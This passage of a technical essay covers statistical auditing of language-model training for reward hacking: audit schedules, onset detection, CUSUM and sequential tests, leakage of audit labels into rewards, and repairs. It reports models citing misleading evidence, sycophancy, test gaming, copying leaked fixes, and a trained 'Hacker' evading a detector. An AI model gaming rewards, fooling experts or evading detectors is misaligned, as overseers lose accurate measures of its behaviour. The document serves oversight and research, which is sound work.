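In the 2022 experiments, when there was no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root, d, therefore grew steadily, and spacing audits evenly by step would have given nearly the same schedule as spacing them evenly in d. The two schedules differ when a penalty or a falling learning rate slows the model's movement. Suppose the divergence reaches 9 nats at step 150 and 16 nats at step 500 (invented figures). If eight audits are spaced evenly in d, six of them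 fall in the first 150 steps, when the model is changing fastest.

Later experiments broadly confirm the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries of Reddit posts, and quality again rose and then fell with distance d from the starting point. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Models that were free to move far from the starting point were often at their best after a quarter of the training data, so an auditor who waited until halfway through such a run would have missed the peak.

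Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model can usefully move given the amount of preference data behind its reward. In their theory, the gain in true reward grows at most like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. They liken training to choosing the best of many random draws with only noisy comparisons to go on. More comparisons make it possible to pick from a larger set, but the best of a larger set is only slightly better. The formula fitted their experiments closely. These used a judge with 70 billion parameters in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons.

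Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further brings no more true improvement, although the reward score may keep rising. An auditor could reasonably schedule audits closer together beyond that point. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold by only 0.7 nats, so it doesn't let a developer safely train much further. In practice the useful distance is shorter still, because the reward model learns little about many prompts from comparisons on another.

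KL divergence can also be misleading. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned against using it to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning produced a far larger divergence than best-of-n for the same effect. They also noted that a model can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, and that a very small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. Learning to cite impressive but irrelevant tables might be such a change. It seems safest to audit after a fixed increase in d or a fixed number of steps, whichever comes first.

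### Going back to find the onset

Scheduled audits may show that a gap opened between two checkpoints, but not exactly when. Knowing when helps the developer decide how much training to undo and look for the cause, which may be something that changed just before then, such as a new batch of prompts or an updated reward model.

The developer should save every checkpoint and store a sample of outputs from every step, with their prompts, reward scores and the text of the pages they cite, so that it can go back and audit earlier steps. Training generates the outputs anyway, and text takes much less space than checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a model with 4 billion parameters takes 8 gigabytes, so 500 copies take 4 terabytes. For a model 100 times as large, 500 copies would take 400 terabytes. If that is too much, the developer could keep every tenth checkpoint but still store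 outputs from every step.

Wang and colleagues tested how well an onset can be detected from stored outputs. They built a detector from a language model that could read outputs from any step, run its own analyses and keep notes. It had access to the prompts, outputs, criteria and total reward, but not to which part of the reward came from the planted bonus. In successful runs, it sampled outputs from across the whole training run, generated a hypothesis about the shortcut, and counted how often the shortcut appeared at widely spaced steps. It then examined the interval where the count rose more closely. In one trace from HealthBench, it found that answers had begun to end with phrases such as "feel free" and dated the change to step 91, which was the reference onset.

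The better version of the detector found the hacking in all six runs, and its onset estimates differed from the reference onsets by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range given by the different thresholds. General-purpose coding agents also found the hacking in every run, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor that checked three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step on its own missed the hacking in half of the runs. Many shortcuts look harmless in a single answer and become visible only when late answers are compared with early ones.

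In an exploratory test with another model, the detector looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and gave the onset as step 631, when the shortcut was already obvious, instead of step 116, when it began. Human auditors could easily make the same mistake if they inspect only the latest outputs. Wang and colleagues advise auditors to show a period when the shortcut was rare, the steps over which it became more common, and a later period when it continued to earn reward.

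All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a clean run. The shortcuts also left visible traces in the text, whereas a citation that doesn't support its claim may look just like one that does until someone reads the source. Software therefore can't do all of the searching in a support audit.

Experts and software can divide the work of finding when support fell. Suppose an audit at step 250 finds a clear gap and the audit at step 188 did not. Experts read the unsupported outputs from step 250 and notice that many cite long government reports for figures that those reports don't contain. Software then counts citations to such reports in the stored outputs from every step and finds a sharp rise around step 205. Experts label fresh samples from just before and just after the rise to check whether support fell there or the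 reports simply became more popular as sources.

Using experts alone would be much more expensive. Narrowing a 62-step interval to about 8 steps takes three rounds of halving, or 375 labels at 125 per round. Pooling outputs from neighbouring steps provides more outputs to sample from, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. The search should also extend somewhat before step 188, because an audit of 125 outputs could easily have missed a gap of 5 points. The search should use fresh samples, because the audit that raised the alarm is more likely than most to have overestimated the gap.

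Stored outputs show what the model produced during training, on the training prompts and with the search results of the time. To test how it would have answered other questions, the developer needs a saved checkpoint, but if the checkpoint uses a live search tool, it will find today's pages. Raters' approval during training is harder to reconstruct, because raters who judge old outputs later may have become more careful, particularly if someone has told them about the problem. The developer should therefore collect some approval judgments throughout training, even at steps where no expert audit is due.

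After finding the onset, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint, but loses the computing done since then and any real improvements the model made. If the reward model was retrained in the meantime on comparisons between misleading answers, restoring only the language model leaves the reward model faulty. The restarted run will also differ from the original because sampling is random. In the coding experiments by Deng and colleagues, models trained with identical recipes began to cheat at different times. If the developer restarts without fixing the reward, the model may find the same shortcut at a different step, so the audit schedule has to start again too.

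## How can a series of audits be tested without false alarms?

If there is never a gap, an auditor who tests ten checkpoints at the 5% level will still raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Each audit has a 95% chance of raising no alarm, so the probability that ten independent audits all raise none is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. If the auditor compares all ten checkpoints with one baseline sample of the same size, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 29%. But the false alarms tend to come together, because an unrepresentative baseline sample distorts every comparison.

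### Dividing the error rate

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false-alarm rate allowed for the whole series by the number of audits. Ten audits tested at 0.5% each have at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, because the chance that at least one event happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This holds no matter how the audits are related.

The correction costs labels. At 0.5%, the gap has to lie 2.81 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, so for 80% power each audit needs

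(2.81 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² = 1.7

times as many labels. Detecting a 10-point gap with 20% disagreement takes 264 outputs per audit instead of 155. If the auditor keeps to 155, power falls from 80% to 49%.

An auditor could divide the 5% chance of a false alarm unequally, reserving half for the checkpoint intended for release and splitting the rest evenly among the other nine. The release audit would then need 1.2 times as many labels as an uncorrected audit, and each of the others would need 1.9 times as many.

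Equal shares also require the number of audits to be known in advance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a division that works for any number of tests, in which test number i gets 6/(π²i²) of the total false-alarm probability. With a total of 5%, the first audit gets 3% and the tenth gets 0.03%, so the tenth needs about 2.5 times as many labels as an uncorrected audit. This suits training runs poorly, because the late checkpoints matter most.

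### Methods for accumulating data

Medical statisticians have long worked on a similar problem, because a trial's organisers want to look at the results several times and stop early if the treatment clearly works. The statisticians' methods need a smaller correction than Bonferroni's, but only because successive looks share data.

Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, set out the model. Every patient's result has the same expected value θ, the treatment effect. At look k, the trial has results from n_k patients in total, with average Ȳ_k and standard deviation σ for a single result. The test statistic is

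Z_k = Ȳ_k √n_k / σ.

The correlation between an earlier look j and a later look k is √(n_j/n_k), where n_j and n_k are the numbers of patients included in each look, because the later average includes all the earlier patients. Ten uncorrected looks at accumulating data therefore produce a false alarm about 19% of the time, compared with 40% for ten independent audits.

Group-sequential tests use these correlations to set their thresholds. Pocock's test uses the same threshold at every look. With five looks, that threshold is a p-value of about 0.016 (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*), while Bonferroni would require 0.01. The O'Brien–Fleming test sets the threshold for its test statistic by dividing a constant by the square root of the share of data collected so far. This makes it very strict at first, but the last of five looks requires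 only a p-value below about 0.04.

Both tests assume equally spaced looks. Lan and DeMets removed this restriction with alpha spending, where alpha is the total chance of a false alarm. The organisers choose in advance how much of it they may use up by the time a fraction t of the data has arrived. Two common choices are

Pocock type: α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(z/√t),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and z is 1.96 for an alpha of 5%. Halfway through, the first has spent 3.1% and the second 0.6%. The timing of the looks may change, but not in response to the results.

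Early stopping can greatly reduce the number of patients a trial enrolls. In a Brazilian trial of a stroke treatment that Ciolino and colleagues describe, the p-value after a quarter of the planned patients was 0.004, below the limit of 0.0125 for that interim analysis, and the investigators stopped enrolling. However, allowing for early stopping requires a larger maximum sample. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* replanned a myeloma trial, which needed 702 patients with O'Brien–Fleming spending and 838 with Pocock spending.

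A confidence sequence goes further and allows any number of looks. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at one sample size fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple version:

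average ± 1.7 √((log log(2t) + 0.72 log(10.4/α)) / t),

where t is the number of observations. The formula applies to independent scores between −1 and 1, so it covers the scores used for the approval-support gap. It is very cautious, though. After 469 labels it gives ±19 points, while an ordinary interval with 15% disagreement gives ±3.5. The formula allows for scores that vary far more than these do, and Howard and colleagues recommend it only where a simple formula is essential. Other versions adapt to the actual variance. At their best, confidence sequences are less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals, which could still mean nearly four times as many labels for the same width.

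### Each checkpoint is a different model

A clinical trial collects data on one treatment throughout, but in an audit series the model changes between samples, and the gap may change with it. Pooling all the labels so far gives an estimate of the average gap over the audited checkpoints. After ten audits with a true gap of 5 points, a jump to 15 at the eleventh raises that average by less than 1 point.

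The newer methods don't remove this difficulty. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed one of them to monitor a model in use, where labels arrive gradually. It calculates an upper bound on the error rate in a baseline sample and a lower confidence sequence for the error rate in use, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. They proved that the false alarm rate stays controlled even if conditions keep drifting, provided that the confidence sequence doesn't assume a constant average. Under drift, however, the method tracks the running risk, which is the average error rate over everything seen so far and would hide a late rise in an audit series.

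Group-sequential tests also lose their main advantage when audits are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that Bonferroni loses power when data accumulate because it ignores the dependence between looks. Audits that each use fresh prompts and labels and a fixed limit have no such dependence. For ten independent audits, the exact significance level per audit is 0.512%, only slightly looser than Bonferroni's 0.5%.

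Methods that accumulate data are still useful within one checkpoint, where the gap is fixed. Suppose experts label outputs from the release checkpoint in three equal batches, with an O'Brien–Fleming test after each. The maximum sample is about 2% larger than for a single test. If the true gap is the size the audit was designed to detect, the experts can stop early 44% of the time and need about 14% fewer labels on average than for a single test.

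*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) tests checkpoints one at a time and measures evidence as the money held by an imaginary bettor. The bettor starts with 1 unit and bets that a changed model's scores differ from the original's. If the two models behave alike, no strategy can make money on average, and the chance that the bettor's total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore check after every batch and report a change once the total reaches 20. The researchers fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and used software to score the outputs for toxicity. For one of the three, the test detected nearly 80% of even the least changed checkpoints, using up to 2,000 prompts per test. When they compared models with themselves, using different random seeds, the test raised a false alarm less than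 5% of the time.

That 5% applies to each checkpoint separately, so over ten checkpoints the overall chance of a false alarm can again exceed 5%. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) monitors Reddit posts with similar tests. It includes an option to restart them at each model release, but warns that running several tests in succession requires care. An auditor who starts a new test at each checkpoint still has to divide the allowed error rate among the tests.

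The right method therefore depends on what the developer wants to know.

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Has the gap exceeded a limit at any checkpoint? | A separate test at each checkpoint, with the error rate divided among them |
| Has the gap started to rise? | A cumulative sum over successive audits |
| Is the gap above the limit now? | A test on the current checkpoint's labels alone, group-sequential if they arrive in batches |
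| What has the average gap been during training? | Pooled labels, with a confidence sequence that allows a changing average |

A developer who asks the third question only once, about a release checkpoint chosen in advance, doesn't need to correct for the earlier audits. Choosing the checkpoint because its audit looked good would bias the answer.

### Cumulative sums

A small rise that lasts may never be large enough for any single audit to detect. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive audits but discards old evidence that points the other way. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give the classical form:

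M_k = (likelihood ratio for audit k) × max(M_(k−1), 1).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new result after a rise, divided by its probability without one. The "max" stops a long run of good audits from pushing the running score so low that it would hide a later problem.

For an audit series, the formula becomes simple arithmetic. Suppose the gap starts at g₀, the auditor wants to detect a rise to g₁, and each measured gap x is normally distributed with standard error s. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

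(g₁ − g₀) × (x − m) / s²,

where m is the midpoint between g₀ and g₁. The factor in front of (x − m) is the same at every audit, so the auditor can leave it out and calculate

C_k = max(0, C_(k−1) + x_k − m).

If the starting gap is 5 points and the target is 10, the auditor keeps a running total, adding the amount by which each measured gap exceeds 7.5 points or subtracting the amount by which it falls short. The auditor never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold h.

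Two averages measure how well this works: the number of audits before a false alarm if nothing changes (the run length), and the number of audits from the rise to the alarm (the detection delay). Raising h lengthens both. Shin and colleagues explain that if the audits are independent and the auditor knows the distributions before and after the rise, no other method with the same run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

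The next table gives approximate values for audits of 150 labels, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The delay is the number of audits after the gap jumps from 5 points to 10 and stays there, including the audit that raises the alarm. The two single-audit tests are one-sided because only a rise in the gap matters. The corrected test divides a 5% error rate among six audits.

| Rule | Audits until a false alarm | Audits to detect the rise |
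|---|---|---|
| Single audit above 10.2 points (uncorrected) | 20 | 2.1 |
| Single audit above 12.5 points (corrected) | 120 | 4.7 |
| Cumulative sum above 4 points | 35 | 2.3 |
| Cumulative sum above 6 points | 100 | 3.1 |
| Cumulative sum above 8 points | 290 | 3.9 |

For this kind of rise, a cumulative sum with a threshold of 8 is better than the corrected test on both measures. The corrected test is slightly better at catching a sudden large jump, because a single audit above 12.5 points sets it off, while a cumulative sum that starts from zero with a threshold of 6 needs 13.5.

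A cumulative sum always gives a false alarm eventually, so its threshold, h, only controls how often false alarms happen. Some detectors limit the chance of any false alarm over an unlimited series, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that they often take longer to detect a change. A training run has a fixed number of audits, so the auditor can set h to suit that number. With six audits, a threshold of 6 points gives about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

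All these figures depend on knowing the starting gap. If the baseline comes from only 150 labels, it could easily be 3 points too low. Every later audit would then seem to show a 3-point rise, and the cumulative sum would give a false alarm after six or seven audits on average instead of 100. Even with 1,500 baseline labels, a baseline one standard error too low would cut that average to about 33 audits.

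Borrowing the baseline from an earlier training run is also risky. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes alarms based on a small language model's internal statistics during training. The alarms caught every kind of deliberate damage within 60 steps, but they also went off in all three tests on a healthy run, despite thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations. This happened because healthy runs with different random seeds differed from each other by more than the noise within any one run.

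The arithmetic above also relies on the normal approximation. Shin and colleagues developed versions that guarantee a minimum run length without assuming a particular distribution, as long as the scores are bounded. These would suit small audits or very unequal sampling weights, where the normal approximation is poor.

### Six audits, worked through

In this hypothetical series of audits, experts check 150 outputs at each of six checkpoints. A large baseline audit estimated the starting gap at 5 points, and the calculation treats that estimate as exact. The true gap stays at 5 points for the first three audits and then rises.

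| Audit | True gap | Approved, unsupported | Rejected, supported | Measured gap | Cumulative sum | Average of all audits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 8 | 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 21 | 5 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 3.3 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 22 | 7 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 12 | 24 | 6 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 14 | 29 | 7 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 9.2 |

The uncorrected test raises an alarm at audit 2, when the measured gap passes 10.2 points, although nothing has changed. Six uncorrected tests have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The real rise starts at audit 4, but the test misses it there by a fraction of a point and detects it at audit 5.

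The corrected test raises no alarm at audit 2 and raises its first at audit 6, when the gap has nearly tripled. The cumulative sum reaches 3.2 points at audit 2, returns to zero after the low result at audit 3, and passes 6 points at audit 5. Neither the fourth result nor the fifth was large enough to pass the corrected limit alone, but together they raised the cumulative sum above 6 points.

The average of all audits ends at 9.2 points, although the current model's gap is 14. A developer who set a limit of 10 points and relied on this average would wrongly conclude that the model was still within the limit.

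### Rules fixed before the first audit

A developer under pressure to finish a training run may find reasons to dismiss an alarm, so the rules should be in writing before any results exist. The rules for the series above could be as follows.

| Level | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | One audit above 10.2 points, or a cumulative sum above 6 | Experts check 400 fresh outputs from the same checkpoint while training continues |
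| Pause | One audit above 12.5 points, or a confirmatory audit above 8.2 | Training stops until an independent group decides what to do |

The confirmatory audit makes it safe to set a sensitive warning level. With its own limit of 8.2 points, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. If there is no rise, six audits produce about 0.3 false warnings on average, and one in twenty of those leads to a pause. The extra checks require about 120 labels per series. The chance of a needless pause is at most about 7%, including pauses that a single high audit can trigger directly. In the example, the confirmatory audit would probably have ruled out the false alarm at audit 2 and confirmed the real one at audit 5, so training would have stopped one audit earlier than under the corrected test alone.

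The confirmatory audit has to use fresh outputs, because the sample that raised the alarm probably overstates the gap. If the confirmatory audit finds no rise, the cumulative sum should restart from zero.

Where to put the levels depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of missing a real rise, and π the chance, before the audit, that the gap has risen to g₁. Acting on the alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of doing nothing is greater. With the likelihood ratio above, this happens when the measured gap exceeds

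m + (s² / (g₁ − g₀)) × ln((1 − π)F / (πM)).

In the example, m is 7.5 points and the factor before the logarithm is about 2. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a rise. If missing a rise and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act above 11.8 points. If missing a rise is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 7.3 points. Each doubling of M relative to F lowers the threshold by 1.4 points.

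The warning level should therefore be lower than the pause level, because a false warning uses a few hundred labels, while a false pause leaves expensive computers idle. The same reasoning applies roughly to the cumulative sum, where doubling M/F, the relative loss from a missed rise, lowers h by about 1.4 points. With 600 labels per audit, each doubling would move either level by only about a third of a point, because stronger evidence makes the levels depend less on M/F. The formula considers only two possible gaps, and M is hard to estimate because it includes the harm to users if no later audit catches the problem. But a developer who uses a 5% error rate by habit is also assuming a value for M/F without examining it.

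In clinical trials, an independent board reviews the interim results, and Ciolino and colleagues advise it to treat statistical limits as guidance and weigh them alongside the other evidence. An audit also needs decision-makers who aren't responsible for the training schedule. However, it would be safer to make the pause automatic and have the board decide when training may resume. A needless pause delays training a little, but if the board had to approve each pause, training would continue while it debated, perhaps for a week.

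The auditor should also test the whole procedure on data with no rise in it. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, studied a monitor that decided when to update a forecasting system. Its false alarm rate had a strict theoretical limit, but the real data violated the assumptions behind it. They recommend checking such monitors under conditions where no alarm is warranted. An auditor with 1,500 baseline labels can shuffle them, split them into ten mock audits of 150, apply the rules, and repeat this many times. Frequent alarms would mean that the standard error is too small, perhaps because of clustered claims. The shuffled labels all come from one period, though, so the auditor still needs anchor items to detect false alarms caused by experts who become stricter over the months of a training run.

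## Why must audit labels stay out of the reward, and how do they leak in?

If a developer rewards a model for passing expert checks, training makes all passing answers more common, including those that experts pass by mistake. The pass rate then rises whether or not the citations improve, so it no longer measures support.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of a model's outputs have support and experts pass all of these. They also wrongly pass a tenth of the other 40%, so the pass rate is 64%. The developer trains the model on the experts' verdicts until nearly every output passes. If training favours all passing outputs equally, supported outputs still outnumber wrongly passed ones by 60 to 4, and true support rises to 94%. But wrongly passed outputs may be easier to learn, for instance because the model can cite the same impressive report for many different claims. If training increases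 them ten times as much as supported outputs, the ratio becomes 60 to 40 and true support is 60%, the same as before training, even though experts now pass nearly every output.

Training on expert verdicts can therefore improve a model a great deal, but more verdicts of the same kind won't show whether it has. Checking fresh outputs doesn't help if the experts make the same mistakes. Automatic judges have a similar problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes an experiment that trained models against judges that reason before scoring. The models' outputs also fooled the "gold" judge meant to measure their true quality, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

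### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

A thought experiment from 2025 compares two ways of using a test. Developers have many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as they intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. 90% of aligned models pass the test and 90% of misaligned models fail it, but a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass.

One developer saves the test for the end of training, discards any model that fails, and trains another from a new idea. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. A second developer penalises the model during training for failing the test. Training probably makes only the tiny change needed to pass, so every model passes and still only 10% are aligned.

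A published reply argues that the line between training on a test and validating with it is one of degree, since both affect which model the developer ends up with. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass).

For the first developer, this is 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds. For the second, the ratio in brackets falls to 1, but training on the test might raise the pre-test odds by shaping the model's habits before it can evade the test. If this made more than half of all models aligned, the second developer would do better. The second developer also needs only one training run, while the first needs between five and six on average.

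The reply also questions whether the ideas succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. The chance falls to 10% for a model that passes on the second attempt and about 1% for one that passes on the third, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. A developer who retrains until a model passes should therefore report how many models failed before it.

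The reply is right that training on a test can sometimes produce a better model. But once aligned and misaligned models pass equally often, the developer can't use a pass to tell which kind they have, and needs another test to find out whether the training worked. The original author assumed a test that is very easy to evade, and accepted that developers can also overfit to a test they use only for validation, though usually much less. For citations, it therefore makes sense to use some expert labels to improve the model and keep others out of training.

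### How labels reach the model

Some routes from an audit into training pass on far more information than others. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If experts check 200 outputs and find support in 70%, their verdicts contain about 176 bits. Using the audit only to choose among ten checkpoints passes on at most 3.3 bits.

Adding the experts' verdicts to the reward model's training data is the most direct way for audit labels to leak into the reward. The reward model then learns to predict the experts' mistakes along with their correct judgments.

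Labels can also leak in when a developer uses them to tune an automatic support checker that later supplies part of the reward. This is easy to overlook, especially if one team builds the checker and another chooses the reward. A few hundred labels can then influence the scores of millions of outputs. Separately, any checker may lose accuracy during training.

Filtering works in a similar way. Developers often train a model on a selection of its own answers, and may remove the ones that experts failed. In the example above, experts pass 640 of every 1,000 answers, and 40 of those 640 lack support. The filtered set has a much smaller share of unsupported answers than the original, but every unsupported answer left in it has persuaded an expert.

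Verdicts can also reach the reward without anyone copying a label. Suppose experts report that raters are too easily impressed by long government reports, and the developer warns the raters about this in new instructions. The next reward model learns from those raters. The approval-support gap may also shrink because the raters now know about this trick, which users do not. A second group of raters who keep the old instructions would let the auditor continue the original series of measurements.

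The least obvious way for audit labels to leak in is through the developer's decisions. A developer may use audit results to choose a checkpoint, a learning rate or a time to stop training, or may test many such choices on the same prompts. The audit then partly determines the chosen model, even though no label enters the training data.

### The best of ten checkpoints

Suppose ten checkpoints all have 70% support, and experts check 200 outputs from each. Each result has a standard error of 3.2 points. The highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best-looking checkpoint appears to have about 75% support although it is no better than the others. Its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the true value about 22% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a checkpoint chosen in advance.

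The table shows how far the best of several equally good checkpoints overstates its support, on average.

| Checkpoints compared | 200 labels each (points) | 800 labels each (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 3.6 |

A developer who tries five learning rates and audits ten checkpoints of each has 50 candidates. The gap between raters and experts is affected in the same way. If the true gap is 10 points at all ten checkpoints and raters and experts disagree on 20% of outputs, the smallest of the ten measured gaps will be about 5 points. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces this error from 5 points to 3.5 if the correlation between checkpoints is 0.5.

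Choosing a checkpoint by audit score is still useful when the checkpoints differ in true support. If the standard deviation of true support across checkpoints is 3.2 points, the same as the sampling error, the chosen checkpoint is on average 3.5 points better than a typical one and appears 7 points better. The developer can keep that checkpoint but needs a new estimate of its support from fresh outputs.

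Using fresh outputs corrects for a lucky sample but not for a preference for checkpoints that mislead experts. Suppose two checkpoints both have 60% true support, but experts wrongly pass 10% of the unsupported outputs from one and 30% from the other. Their measured support will be 64% and 72%. The developer would pick the more misleading checkpoint, and a fresh audit by the same experts would still measure 72%.

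### Methods for reusing labels

Adaptive data analysis is the study of what happens when someone uses the same data to answer a series of questions and lets each answer influence the next question. An auditor faces this problem when testing successive versions of a support checker on the same expert-labelled outputs.

In an extreme case, a person can get a good score without learning anything. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this in machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard shows how accurate each contestant's predictions are on hidden labels. In the paper's attack, a contestant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each set kept matches the hidden labels slightly better than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions scored on 4,000 labels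 are enough to produce a combination that appears 57% accurate but would be right only half the time on any other labels.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. A contestant therefore learns nothing from small random differences. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.04 there can be at most about 25 improvements, however many submissions there are. With k submissions and n labels, the error in the best reported score is at most roughly

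(log k / n)^(1/3).

Raising the number of submissions from 10 to 1,000 increases this bound by about 44%. If the leaderboard reported every score precisely, the error under attack could grow with the square root of the number of submissions, which would be a tenfold increase over the same range.

Halving the error in the Ladder's guarantee takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times for an ordinary sample. Under Blum and Hardt's full formula, it takes about 26,000 labels to keep the best reported score within 10 points of the truth through ten versions of a checker, with 95% confidence. Using a fresh sample for each version would take about 300 labels per version, or 3,000 in total, by a similarly cautious bound. On these figures, the Ladder needs fewer labels than fresh samples only after about 80 versions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports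 that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant uses. Ten teams at one company who compared their scores would have the same effect as ten accounts.

These are worst-case figures, and ordinary use is often much less harmful. Blum and Hardt took 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition and ranked them using a version that sets its own margin. The rankings were nearly the same as on the usual leaderboard, but contestants in that competition had not overfitted much anyway.

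*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes another method, Thresholdout, often called the reusable holdout. It requires one set of labels that the developer can study freely and another that stays hidden. When the developer asks how accurate a checker is, software calculates its accuracy on both sets. If the two figures are close, the software returns the one from the open set, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden set's figure with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

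With high probability, Thresholdout's answers stay close to the true values even if each question depends on earlier answers. The proof uses differential privacy, which limits how much one label can affect the probability of any answer. With a budget of B, a noise rate of σ and n hidden labels, changing one label can multiply that probability by at most e^(2B/(σn)). For a budget of ten and a noise rate of 2 points, keeping this factor to about 1.1 takes 10,000 hidden labels. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad ideas the method can handle grows only with the square of the number of hidden labels.

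Neither method suits the main series of audits. Each new checkpoint produces new outputs, which experts have to label whatever the developer does with the old labels. The Ladder would also hide the declines an audit looks for, because it reports only improvements. If support fell from 75% to 60%, it would keep reporting 75%. Its underlying idea is still useful when a developer needs to know only whether to continue training. The developer can then learn that the gap is within the limit without seeing the exact figure or the prompts.

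### Repairing what the audit finds

A developer who finds that a model cites misleading evidence should fix the problem, which would be impossible if every label were kept secret. How the developer uses the finding matters, because some fixes reward the model for avoiding detection.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes both kinds of repair. Models being trained to fix bugs in existing software sometimes downloaded a newer release and copied the fix. Xiaomi deleted later versions from the software's history, removed other traces of the solution, and blocked network access. It then had a "hack agent" search for remaining shortcuts, and kept repairing the tasks and rerunning the search until the agent found none. During training, Xiaomi continued to audit records of the model's attempts and closed further shortcuts it found.

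A grader model also compared attempts at the same task. If it found evidence that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, it set that attempt's reward to zero. The share of attempts with confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training.

Blocking a download removes the opportunity to cheat, so the model gains nothing by disguising the attempt. A penalty for confirmed hacks, however, gives disguised hacks an advantage. The 2% figure is therefore hard to interpret, since it counts only detected hacks. If the grader caught one hack in five, a true rate of 9% would appear as 1.8%. Downloading a published fix leaves clear evidence in the record, so the grader may well have caught a much larger share. A low detected rate would be less reassuring for misleading citations, which leave no such evidence.

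If an audit shows that the reward model has been judging quotes out of context, giving it the whole cited page might be the equivalent of blocking the download. This uses the experts' diagnosis without making their verdicts part of the reward. Penalising every citation of the kind that experts flagged would be closer to Xiaomi's grader.

Sometimes there is no specific loophole to remove, and a penalty is the only practical repair. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, built a detector to apply such a penalty. They trained one model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model while evading detection, and a second, the Auditor, to detect the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity. They then froze the Auditor and, during ordinary training, multiplied each reward by a power of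 the Auditor's estimated probability that the response was genuine. Genuine responses kept about 80% of their reward, compared with 5% to 7% for exploitative ones.

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing coding tests without solving the problem.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | Training with the Auditor |
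|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

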